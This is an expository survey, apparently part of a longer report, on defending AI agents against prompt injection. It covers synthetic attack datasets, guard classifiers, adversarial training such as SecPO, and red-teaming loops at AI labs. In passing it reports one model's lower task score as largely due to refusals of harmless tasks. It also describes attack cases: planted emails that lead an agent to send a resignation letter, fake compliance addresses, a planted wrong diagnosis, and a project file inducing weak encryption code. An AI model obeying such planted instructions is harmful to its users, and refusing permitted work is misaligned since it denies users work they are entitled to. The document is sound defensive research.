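The method is no better than Meta-SecAlign against the standard attack, but it does better against an attacker that adapts. After training, Llama completed more harmless tasks, while Qwen, the stronger agent, completed fewer.

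Training Qwen on the same attacked runs and correct actions, but without the reflections, did little to stop the adaptive attacker, which succeeded 60% of the time, about as often as against the untrained model. Adding reflections that described the attack but left out the agent's own mistakes did not help either, and the attacker succeeded 65% of the time. A developer who generates thousands of attacked runs and trains an agent only to copy the correct actions may therefore gain very little protection against an adaptive attacker.

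The protection also takes time whenever the agent runs, because it relies partly on written reasoning. With that reasoning switched off, the trained Qwen agent fell for 14.33% of AgentDojo attacks instead of 1.05%. With it on, the agent wrote an average of 370 tokens of reasoning, which would take 3.7 seconds at 100 tokens a second. This adds no delay for an agent that already reasons in writing, and untrained Qwen wrote even more. But a robot that updates its controls every 20 milliseconds could not use this defence for individual movements.

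### Web pages for agents that read screens

Some agents work from screenshots as well as text, so their guards need examples in both forms. *WebAgentGuard* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to write 20 web pages on each of 164 topics, drawing on 230 design styles. To make an attacked version of a page, the researchers inserted an instruction at a random point in its code, then took a screenshot and extracted the visible text. Because the clean and attacked versions share the same design, a guard cannot use the design to tell them apart.

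GPT-5 also wrote a user request for each page and, for some examples, step-by-step reasoning that led to the known verdict. The researchers discarded reasoning that gave away the verdict in advance or reached the wrong one. They used 1,921 examples to teach the guard to reason in this format, 3,454 for reinforcement learning and 1,000 for testing.

The guard's 8-billion-parameter version caught 98.4% of attacks on the generated test pages, with no false alarms. GPT-4.1, without special training, caught only 49.8%. Chen, Cao and colleagues also tested the models on popular real websites to which they had added malicious pop-ups. There the guard caught 90.2% of attacks, with a false alarm rate of about 8%, inferred from its published scores. GPT-4.1 caught 80.1% with no false alarms, so its overall accuracy was almost the same. The guard's smaller, 4-billion-parameter version caught 96.8% of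 attacks on the generated pages but only 70.6% on the real websites.

The training is still worthwhile for speed and for catching some kinds of attack. On VPI-Bench, a separate set of attacks on web agents, the larger guard caught 87.6% of them, compared with 69.6% for GPT-4.1. The guard takes 3.24 seconds per page but runs alongside agents that need 5 to 8 seconds to choose an action, so it usually finishes first.

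### Generated scenes for robots

A browser renders a generated page the same way as a real one, but a simulator only approximates the glare, blur and half-hidden objects that a robot's camera would record.

The correct continuation is also harder to obtain. A false sign in a simulated lobby doesn't change the robot's proper route, so a developer can keep the movements from a clean run and redraw the images. A generated hazard, such as a person standing beside the cart, changes what the robot should do, so the developer needs a planner or a human operator to produce a new safe path. For a vision-language-action model, that path must include the individual movements, which a language model cannot simply write out as it would an email.

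A simulator can supply some labels automatically, because it records whether a robot hit someone or left a cart across an exit. The stoppability monitor for humanoids and the replacement-action guard for cars both learned from simulated outcomes. A simulator cannot determine labels that depend on permission, such as whether the person giving the order had the authority to have the cart moved.

Developers often randomize the lighting, textures and camera positions so that a model does not depend on one simulated look. This does not cover hazards that nobody thought to generate, or sensor faults that the simulator leaves out. Adding simulated images can also make a guard miss more attacks, as it did with EMBGuard in the household benchmark. Developers should therefore keep some real recordings for testing. If a guard caught every attack in 100 independent recordings, that would show only that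 its miss rate on similar attacks is below about 3%, with 95% confidence.

### One verdict or one for each step

The simplest label is a single verdict on a whole trajectory. This is enough for a guard that reviews finished tasks, but a guard that has to stop the resignation letter needs labels that identify which action was wrong. If a developer marked every step of the run as unsafe, the guard would learn to block harmless steps such as searching the inbox.

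*AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) gives every step one of four labels. A step is *benign* if it serves the user and *hijacked* if it serves the attacker. The step at which the agent reads the planted text is an *injection point* if the agent later obeys the text, and a *failed injection* if the agent refuses. StepGuard's training data marks each action as safe or unsafe. The table applies both schemes to the resignation attack.

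| Agent's action | *AgentDrift* label | StepGuard label |
|---|---|---|
| Searches the inbox | Benign | Safe |
| Opens the planted email | Injection point | Safe |
| Sends the resignation letter | Hijacked | Unsafe |
| Writes the out-of-office reply | Benign | Safe |

An operator can also use the *AgentDrift* labels to see which email to distrust and which action to try to undo. But a developer training a guard to block actions should not treat an injection point as unsafe, since opening the email was reasonable.

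Both projects decide the labels before generating the trajectory. For StepGuard, a language model writes a plan that marks one action as the first unsafe one, and a program rejects plans that mark none or several. The model then follows the plan to simulate the agent and its tools, and labels each action with an explanation. With equal numbers of examples, adding labels for partly completed trajectories raised average accuracy on three benchmarks from 80.4% to 83.8%.

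For *AgentDrift*, Llama 3.3 70B wrote each trajectory in a single call, following a prescribed order of labels. In a full hijack, for example, one or more benign steps come before the injection point, and every later step is hijacked. In a delayed attack, the agent returns to its normal work after reading the planted text and later carries out one hijacked step. The finished collection has 12,536 trajectories and 71,024 labelled steps.

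Exact instructions made the labels much more accurate. With an early, loosely worded prompt, fewer than one in ten labels on attacked trajectories were correct. After Pinjari and Saint-Germain wrote explicit rules, a manual audit of 1,200 trajectories found 99.6% correct. However, the labels describe events that Llama made up, including the agent's failures. No agent read the planted text. The attempts in the self-reflection data are real choices by the agent in training, although the surrounding run is artificial.

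### Harmless examples that resemble attacks

A guard trained only on attacks and ordinary office work can do well by looking for alarming words, but it would then block legitimate work that contains them. In *AgentDrift*, at least one term from a list of 26 suspicious words and phrases appears in 71.0% of successful attacks and only 23.9% of ordinary harmless trajectories. Such a term also appears in 94.7% of the attacks that the agent resisted and in 97.3% of 1,500 harmless trajectories written to look suspicious, such as one in which an email asks for a document to be sent to the company's own audit address.

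Training data also needs examples of sensitive tools being used harmlessly. Including such examples in StepGuard's training data raised its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, from 69.2 to 75.2 on a test of requests for harmful actions. But harmless use of a sensitive tool still accounted for 134 of the 307 false alarms that Zheng and colleagues examined from the finished guard. Another 79 involved suspicious content that the agent had handled safely.

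### A guard that runs on an ordinary processor

AgentRedGuard, the 142-million-parameter classifier described earlier, was trained on only 660 attacks and 3,070 harmless tool responses. Dingeto and Leeney of the software company StackOne took these from runs of complete agents in simulated versions of services such as Gmail and Salesforce. An attacking model wrote new text for each run and could revise it up to four times after feedback from a judge model. The attacks avoid crude commands. A typical one is a note in a customer's record claiming that summaries should now go to a new compliance address.

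On four services that the researchers left out of the training data, the guard caught 132 of 133 attacks (99.2%) and raised no false alarms on 110 harmless responses. With so few harmless responses, the 95% interval for the false alarm rate extends up to 2.7%. At that rate, an agent that read 50 harmless responses would have about a 75% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors were independent.

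The harmless responses may also have been too easy to classify. Dingeto and Leeney say that their attacks share surface features that a small classifier can learn, including audit notices and governance footers. They took the 110 harmless responses from runs without such footers. Real business email is full of legitimate footers like these, so a company should test the guard on its own messages before relying on the zero false-positive rate.

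Other guards did much worse on these attacks. Prompt Guard 2, a small classifier from Meta, caught none, and a larger one from Protect AI caught 9.8% while flagging 13.6% of the harmless responses. None of the four guards in the comparison had been trained on attacks in tool responses. A few hundred examples of such attacks can evidently help a guard more than a large collection of other examples.

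### Templates that give the answer away

Generated samples can repeat the same details even when nearly all of them are unique. In *AgentDrift*, 99.7% of the tool outputs with planted text are unique, but 28.9% include an address at the same invented domain, ext-audit.com. Among the harmless trajectories written to look suspicious, 75.3% mention $5,000. A classifier could score well by associating the domain with attacks and the sum with harmless trajectories, without learning what distinguishes the two.

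The names of people and companies reveal even more about the labels. Several generation jobs started at the same time, and many invented their own casts of characters, so a given person often appears only in attacks or only in harmless runs. Pinjari and Saint-Germain built a test that looks up each cast in the training data and predicts its most common category. Without using any information about the agent's actions, the test separated successful attacks from other trajectories with 86.1% accuracy, compared with 55.8% for always guessing "no attack". In the email portion, where all the jobs drew on the same 47 casts, its accuracy fell to 47.7%.

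Developers can replace names and addresses with neutral placeholders that preserve the relationships between them, or keep each set of names and addresses entirely in either the training or the test data. They can also train a deliberately crude classifier to see how many attacks it catches. One that used six simple features, such as the length of the run and whether a message went outside the company, caught 88.0% of full hijacks but only 23.1% of delayed attacks and 8.2% of attacks in which the agent obeyed briefly and then recovered. A high score on full hijacks alone is therefore weak evidence that a guard works well.

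Different models may also generate attacks with similar pretexts. Llama generated made-up audit addresses for *AgentDrift*, and the Claude models that generated AgentRedGuard's training attacks often used made-up compliance addresses. If models tend to use the same pretext, a guard trained on one model's attacks could pass a test written by another model and still fail against a person who uses a different pretext.

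### Errors passed on by the generator

A language model that reviews generated examples can repeat the mistakes of the model that wrote them. Pinjari and Saint-Germain had Llama check its own trajectories. It rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 harmless ones that resembled attacks, often with the explanation that their suspicious content should count as malicious. The manual audit found that these rejections were wrong. Filtering the data by Llama's verdicts would have removed almost all the examples that train a guard not to flag harmless behavior.

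StepGuard's data carries a similar risk, because the same model, GLM-5.1, planned the attacks, simulated the agents and tools, labelled the steps and scored the results. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their guard may inherit the model's errors. They tested the guard on 100 runs from an NVIDIA dataset whose labels they had checked by hand. It flagged 88% of the unsafe runs and raised false alarms on 24% of the safe ones. Half of the safe runs contained an attack that the agent had resisted, which makes this a harder test than ordinary office work.

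### Testing on attacks from another source

Developers can check whether a guard has learned more than patterns specific to its attack generator by testing it on attacks from a source not used in training. Two Claude models generated all of AgentRedGuard's training attacks. The guard missed 0.8% of further attacks by the same models, 10.0% of attacks by Gemini 3 Flash and 14.5% of attacks by GPT-5.4-mini. It had clearly learned something general, but testing it only on the Claude models' attacks would have understated its miss rate on the other models' attacks by a factor of 12 to 18.

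Zheng and colleagues instead held back whole categories of risk. They trained a version of StepGuard on only two, jailbreaks and instructions planted in outside content, and tested it on the other six, such as corrupted tool outputs. It judged 74.9% of those cases correctly, compared with 49.6% for the untrained model. Training on all eight categories raised this only to 76.8%. However, the training data and the test use closely related lists of risks, so the test cases may have resembled the training data in general style even though their categories were new.

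Some gaps do need new data. StepGuard was relatively weak at recognising openly harmful requests. Training it on 1,000 more examples raised its F1 score on a test of such requests by 7.8 points, with almost no loss on a test of planted instructions.

### Tasks that change as the agent works

Synthetic data can also oversimplify what a model has to learn. In both the self-reflection data and the WebAgentGuard data, the agent should ignore every instruction that the generator plants. A model trained on such data could learn to treat all instructions in outside content as attacks. But a checkout page may legitimately tell an agent to log in first, and the user's task may depend on the agent doing so.

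*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built to expose this shortcut. Each of its 60 tasks, which cover shopping, GitHub and daily life, requires the agent to change its plan and follow at least one helpful instruction from outside. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require such replanning. AgentDyn combines its tasks with 28 unwanted ones to make 560 attack cases, and places the attacks where an outsider could plausibly write, such as in an advertising banner. The table shows results for a GPT-4o agent.

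| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Classifies outside text | 60.0% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard | Classifies outside text | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Protect AI's detector | Classifies outside text | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| CaMeL | Turns the request into a fixed program in advance | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DRIFT | Plans in advance but can approve changes | 30.0% | 0.8% |

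CaMeL stops every attack because the agent never completes any task. The benchmark is designed so that any defence that rejects all outside instructions fails every task. Real work probably includes many tasks that don't need such instructions, so the results show which defences rely on rejecting them all, but not how often this would cause failures in everyday office work.

StepGuard, which was trained only on synthetic data, held up better. In Zheng and colleagues' tests with a different agent, it reduced successful attacks on *AgentDyn*, where tasks change, from 21.2% to 9.3%, a 56% reduction, while completed tasks fell from 73.3% to 66.7%. On AgentDojo, where tasks are mostly static, it had reduced successful attacks from 25.1% to 1.2%, a reduction of about 95%.

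A generator could cover more of these cases by sometimes inserting a genuine instruction, such as a shop's request for a code it has just emailed to the user, and labelling following it as correct. The developer would then have to produce a new continuation for each such example, because the clean run would no longer contain the correct response.

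## What adversarial training achieves and how it ages

A developer who has a supply of attacks can use them to train the agent to resist. Most of the datasets in the previous section were finished before training began. In *adversarial training*, the developer instead keeps attacking the model while it learns, so that it always trains on attacks that work against its latest version.

### The objective

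Researchers write adversarial training as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

min_θ E_(x, y) [ max_(δ ∈ Δ) L(θ, x ⊕ δ, y) ]

- *θ* stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.
- *x* is an ordinary task, including the outside content the agent reads, and *y* is the correct response.
- *δ* is the text an attacker plants, and *Δ* is the set of all texts the attacker could plant there.
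- *x ⊕ δ* is the task with that text planted in it.
- *L* is the loss, which is high when the model is unlikely to respond with *y*.
- *E* is the average over all the training tasks.

For each task, the inner part finds the planted text that does the most damage. The outer part then adjusts the weights to reduce the average damage across tasks.

No search can try every possible text, so the developer trains on the worst attack found, which may be much milder than the worst possible. A low training loss can therefore mean that the model is robust or that the search was weak. The problem is less severe in image recognition, where the method began, because pixel values can change by tiny amounts, which makes harmful changes easier to calculate, whereas text changes by whole tokens.

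### How SecPO trains a model

SecPO, the method from Chen, Peng and colleagues, whose attack search appeared earlier, trains on pairs of good and bad responses. In one example, the user asks for a program that finds the prime numbers in a range. The attacker plants text, disguised as a system note, stating that a final validation step requires an anagram of "fire". The good response is the program the undefended model wrote when given the task without the attack, and the bad response is the anagram, "rife".

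An earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign, trains on pairs of the same kind. Both methods measure how strongly the model prefers the good response when it reads the attacked task:

P = log (probability of the good response / probability of the bad response)

They compare this with a reference preference, *R*, taken from the undefended model, and minimise

loss = −log σ(β × (P − R))

where σ converts a number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.1, controls how much the difference counts. Meta-SecAlign calculates *R* by giving the undefended model the attacked task. SecPO gives it the clean task instead.

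This small change matters because the undefended model often gives the bad response a higher probability than the good one when the attack is in its input. In an invented example, suppose the bad response is then 100 times as likely as the good one, but on the clean task the good response is 1,000 times as likely as the bad one. Halfway through training, the new model gives both responses equal probability on the attacked input, so *P* is 0. Under Meta-SecAlign, *P* − *R* is already +4.6, because the new model is much better than its insecure reference. Under SecPO, *P* − *R* is −6.9, and training pushes about 1.7 times as hard on this example as under Meta-SecAlign.

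SecPO also replaces Meta-SecAlign's stock attacks with ones found by search. The team trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on 256 pairs at a time, searching for attacks on the current version of the model before each update. One pass through the data takes about 75 updates, and the search rarely found an effective attack after about the 30th. The team then reused the attacks from this run to train Qwen3.6-27B, without attacking that model during training.

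### Results against new attacks

The table shows how often attacks succeeded on short tasks. The fixed attacks are six standard templates. The genetic search creates new attacks from earlier ones, with up to 800 attempts per task. The trained attacker is a model trained with reinforcement learning to attack each defended model. SecPO's training used neither the genetic search nor the trained attacker.

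| Model and attack | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign's loss, searched attacks | SecPO's loss, searched attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, fixed attacks | 98.1% | 1.8% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Llama, genetic search | 100.0% | 89.1% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| Llama, trained attacker | 98.7% | 95.1% | 23.5% | 7.0% |
| Qwen, fixed attacks | 98.9% | 2.9% | 5.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen, genetic search | 100.0% | 93.7% | 60.9% | 13.3% |
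| Qwen, trained attacker | 98.1% | 94.0% | 6.5% | 1.8% |

Meta-SecAlign looks almost as good as SecPO against fixed attacks but gives very little protection against attackers who adapt. The fourth column separates the effects of SecPO's two changes, better attacks and a new loss. The better attacks account for most of the improvement on Llama, while the new loss made the larger difference against the genetic search on Qwen.

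None of the training examples involved an agent using tools over several steps, yet the protection carried over to such tasks. The trained Qwen model resisted all 949 of AgentDojo's standard attacks. The genetic search succeeded in only seven of the 80 AgentDojo cases from the earlier cost comparison, though with so few cases the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 3.6% to 17.2%. On DTaP-Bench, a set of 1,838 attacks on realistic agent tasks, 50.8% of attacks succeeded against the undefended model and 7.6% against the trained one.

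Some of those attacks are hard to recognise because they concern the user's own task. In one, the user wants a diagnosis for a patient, and the attacker plants an instruction to give a wrong but plausible-sounding one. Across 481 such cases, attacks succeeded 12.3% of the time with SecPO and 55.1% with Meta-SecAlign.

Training had little effect on the model's usefulness. Qwen's average score on six tests of science, mathematics and following instructions was 88.9% before training and 89.1% after. On AgentDyn, where agents that ignore every outside instruction do badly, Qwen completed 43 of 60 tasks both before and after, though 60 tasks are too few to rule out a moderate loss.

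Robustness may reduce task completion more in other models. Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% of the AgentDyn tasks and GPT-5.5 completed 83.3%. Chen, Peng and colleagues inspected the runs and attributed much of Claude's lower score to refusals of harmless tasks.

The attacks that still succeed against SecPO tend to look like routine parts of the user's task. In one case, the user asked the agent to repair a programming environment. According to a project file, the tests would pass only if the agent also created a helper program with weak encryption code. The agent made the repair and created the program. In 75 of the 140 successful DTaP attacks, the agent also completed the user's task, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

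SecPO also depends on the software around the model to label outside content correctly. OpenClaw labelled group messages as the user's own words, so a model trained with SecPO would have no basis for treating them as untrusted.

### Why attack data ages

A new version of a model may resist attacks that fooled the old one. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) tested text strings that software had tuned to the internals of Qwen3-4B. On tasks where the tuning had worked, strings fitted to a single task succeeded 61.3% of the time on that model, 24.7% on the larger Qwen3-32B and 1.9% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Strings tuned for general use transferred better within the Qwen family, succeeding 47.5% of the time on Qwen3-4B and 36.0% on Qwen3-32B.

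Other attacks remain almost as effective when the model changes. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) describes malicious web pages that researchers had optimised against Qwen3-VL-8B. They kept the pages that worked in at least two of three runs and showed them to agents built on Gemma and Muse models. With one of the defences in place, the pages succeeded 87% to 95% of the time. Tuned strings probably transfer less well because they rely on quirks of one model's internals, whereas a convincing page may mislead many models. The Gemma and Muse models are fairly small, though, and a more robust target might have resisted more of the pages.

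Old attacks can still be good training data even when they no longer work well as attacks. With Meta-SecAlign's loss, the genetic search succeeded 29.2% of the time on Llama, which had trained on fresh attacks, and 60.9% on Qwen, which had trained on reused ones. This is consistent with reused attacks being less useful for training, although the two models differ in other ways. With SecPO's loss, the rates were nearly equal, at 12.3% on Llama and 13.3% on Qwen. A developer with a good training method may therefore not need to repeat the expensive search for every new model.

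Fixed attacks become outdated fastest when used as tests. Reflection ran AgentDojo's standard attack on eleven open-weight models for its *Beam Model Technical Report*. The attack succeeded in 17.9% of 949 attempts on DeepSeek V4 Flash, but never on its successor, V4.1 Flash. The attack has long been public, so the newer model's developers may have trained on it. If so, the score of zero may mean only that the model has learned to resist one template. The report warns that the test does not measure resistance to attackers who adapt.

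### Why defences age

A defence that stays the same gives attackers time to study it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) found that attackers who adapted to published defences could break most of them. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also reports that, on Llama 3.1, adaptive attacks did better than fixed ones against every type of defence tested.

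OpenAI's answer is to keep repeating the attack and the training. In December 2025, OpenAI described a loop for its Atlas browser agent:

1. The automated attacker finds a new kind of attack that works.
2. OpenAI trains an updated agent, giving priority to attacks that the current one fails to resist.
3. Engineers use the records of successful attacks to improve the monitoring, the agent's safety instructions and other safeguards.
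4. OpenAI releases the new agent and starts again.

The company can also feed in methods it sees real attackers using. It does not expect the loop to end, because it thinks prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

How well users are protected in the meantime depends on how quickly OpenAI finds new attacks, retrains the agent and releases the update. In a hypothetical case where outsiders discover a new kind of attack every 60 days and OpenAI takes 15 days after each discovery to complete these steps, users are exposed a quarter of the time. If the internal attacker finds an attack before outsiders do, users may never be exposed to it.

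By July 2026, OpenAI had made the loop part of training its main models, using GPT-Red or its predecessors on every major release since GPT-5.3. An early version of GPT-Red found an attack called "Fake Chain-of-Thought", which succeeded over 95% of the time on GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports that the rate had fallen below 10% on GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of the model's general ability.

### The newest models

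OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) shows that resistance is still improving. GPT-5.6 Sol had resisted 96.23% of GPT-Red's attempts to plant instructions in outside content, and GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79%. The failure rate fell about 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

The improvement was smaller on attacks from another source. Gray Swan tested both models on 1,810 attacks selected from its public competitions. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. If the attempts were independent, the success rate per attempt would have fallen from about 2.1% to 0.6%, a factor of 3.5. OpenAI had trained Astra against its own automated attacker, so a larger gain on that attacker's attempts is unsurprising. Gray Swan's result is the better guide to how well Astra would resist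 attacks from outsiders.

Even that may be optimistic, because the attacks came from competitions held before Astra's release. An attacker who can test draft attacks on the current model is more dangerous. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) used Google's Gemini 4 Argon to attack several models, including Argon itself. Argon was the most robust target, but it resisted only 87% of attacks when the attacker could query it 150 times, and 66% at the largest budget.

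Anthropic's models also rank near the top on outside tests. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the lowest attack success rate yet on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark. Such rankings compare models on the same attacks and do not measure how well any of them would resist an attacker with time to adapt.

### Hardening a check

Developers can also repeatedly attack a runtime check and fix the weaknesses they find. Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code in August 2026, Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research attack its classifier for two weeks. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work and shared the ones that succeeded.

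Anthropic strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more information, such as whether a code repository is public or private. This helps when the action alone doesn't show whether it is harmful. Sending a file to a repository, for example, may be routine if the repository is private but a leak if it is public.

Apollo then tested the classifier again, including on attacks it had never shared with Anthropic. Among these unshared attacks, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and unshared attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. If the miss rate on the unshared attacks also started at 12%, it would have ended at 6% + 0.02 × 88%, or about 7.8%. So the improvement seems to extend beyond the attacks that Anthropic had seen. Apollo designed the attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses,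 so 7% is not an estimate of its miss rate in normal use.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection with 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, running each ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with auto mode on. With no permission checks, 0.09% succeeded on average.

These results are good evidence that the models resisted this set of attacks, but they provide almost no evidence about whether auto mode helped. A 0.09% success rate over 2,160 attempts across three models is about two successes. If auto mode made no difference, there would still be about a 13% chance of seeing none. The ten runs of each scenario are closely related, so it is safer to count each scenario once. On that count, 72 failed attacks in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 4% on new scenarios.

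Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, so none of the tested models faced attacks fitted to its own weaknesses. The attacks still succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex 19.03% of the time when the model had full access, and 5.83% of the time with Codex's own reviewing agent switched on. This comparison does show a runtime check stopping attacks, because some attacks succeeded without it. OpenAI updated its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the results, so the 5.83% figure may be out of date.

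### Training or checking

A trained agent can resist attacks without taking longer to act, since training changes the model's weights and adds no step at runtime. Chen, Peng and colleagues also compressed their Qwen model to run on a single RTX 5090 graphics card, and made it write about 2.6 times as fast by letting a small model draft its words. None of the standard attacks in AgentDojo or AgentDyn succeeded against this version. However, the self-reflection agents from Wang, Li and colleagues lost much of their resistance when they stopped reasoning in writing, which takes time.

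For a busy agent, training can also use less computing time than checking. Training Qwen on the finished SecPO data took 56 processor-hours. If each 0.6-second StepGuard check occupied one similar processor, the same computing time would cover about 336,000 checks, enough for some 80,000 AgentDojo tasks. The true number is probably higher, because a server can process several checks at once and because the comparison leaves out the work of finding the attacks. But a popular agent might handle that many tasks in a day, while the training lasts until the developer replaces the model.

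A robot with 20 milliseconds between commands has time for few defences other than adversarial training, fixed rules and probes on the model's activations. The closest evidence that training would work on a robot comes from a test in which attackers wrote instructions on images of documents. SecPO's Qwen model had trained only on text, but no attack succeeded for any of three goals, even with 1,600 attempts. Against Meta-SecAlign, the attackers succeeded 77% to 100% of the time. Reading documents is very different from controlling a robot arm, however, and training a vision-language-action model in the same way would require attacks paired with correct movements, which are much harder to obtain.

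A small guard can meet a moderately tight deadline, but an adaptive attacker may fool it easily. Chen, Peng and colleagues collected published results for Gemini 2.5 Pro on AgentDojo. Adaptive attacks succeeded in every case against the model alone and in 94% of cases when the small classifier PromptGuard screened its inputs. Bigger or more elaborate defences did little better. The attack success rate was still 90% with Google's Model Armor service and 89% with MELON, which looks for tool calls that do not depend on the user's request.

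A larger guard can catch more unfamiliar attacks. Doubling WebAgentGuard's size made little difference on generated pages like those it had trained on, but raised the share of attacks it caught on real websites by about 20 percentage points. But a larger guard is usually slower, and a larger model is not always more robust. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, planted instructions succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, slightly more often than against its sister models Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%).

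When the deadline limits a guard's size, better training data is the main way left to improve it. An experiment on agents suggests how much attack quality can matter. Chen, Peng and colleagues replaced the planted texts in the training data for SecOPD, a separate training method for models that reason in writing, with SecPO's searched attacks. They kept everything else the same, including the number of examples. The genetic search's success rate fell from 86.7% to 34.4%, and the rate on DTaP-Bench fell from 48.4% to 15.5%. Guards might benefit in the same way, but they learn a different task. Together with the WebAgentGuard results, these results indicate that both size and data matter, but they don't show how many training attacks a guard of a given size needs.

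Developers can of course combine a trained agent with a guard. If *a* is the share of attacks that fool the agent and *m* is the share of those that the guard also misses, then

share of attacks that succeed = a × m

If the agent falls for 10% of attacks and the guard misses 10% of those, only 1% succeed. But *m*, the guard's miss rate on attacks that fool the agent, may be much higher than its overall miss rate. The attacks that beat SecPO often looked like a normal part of the user's task, and a guard could easily mistake them for that too. If it missed half of the attacks that fooled the agent, 5% of all attacks would succeed. To estimate *m*, a developer has to test the guard on attacks that have already fooled the agent, and these become harder to find as the agent becomes more robust.
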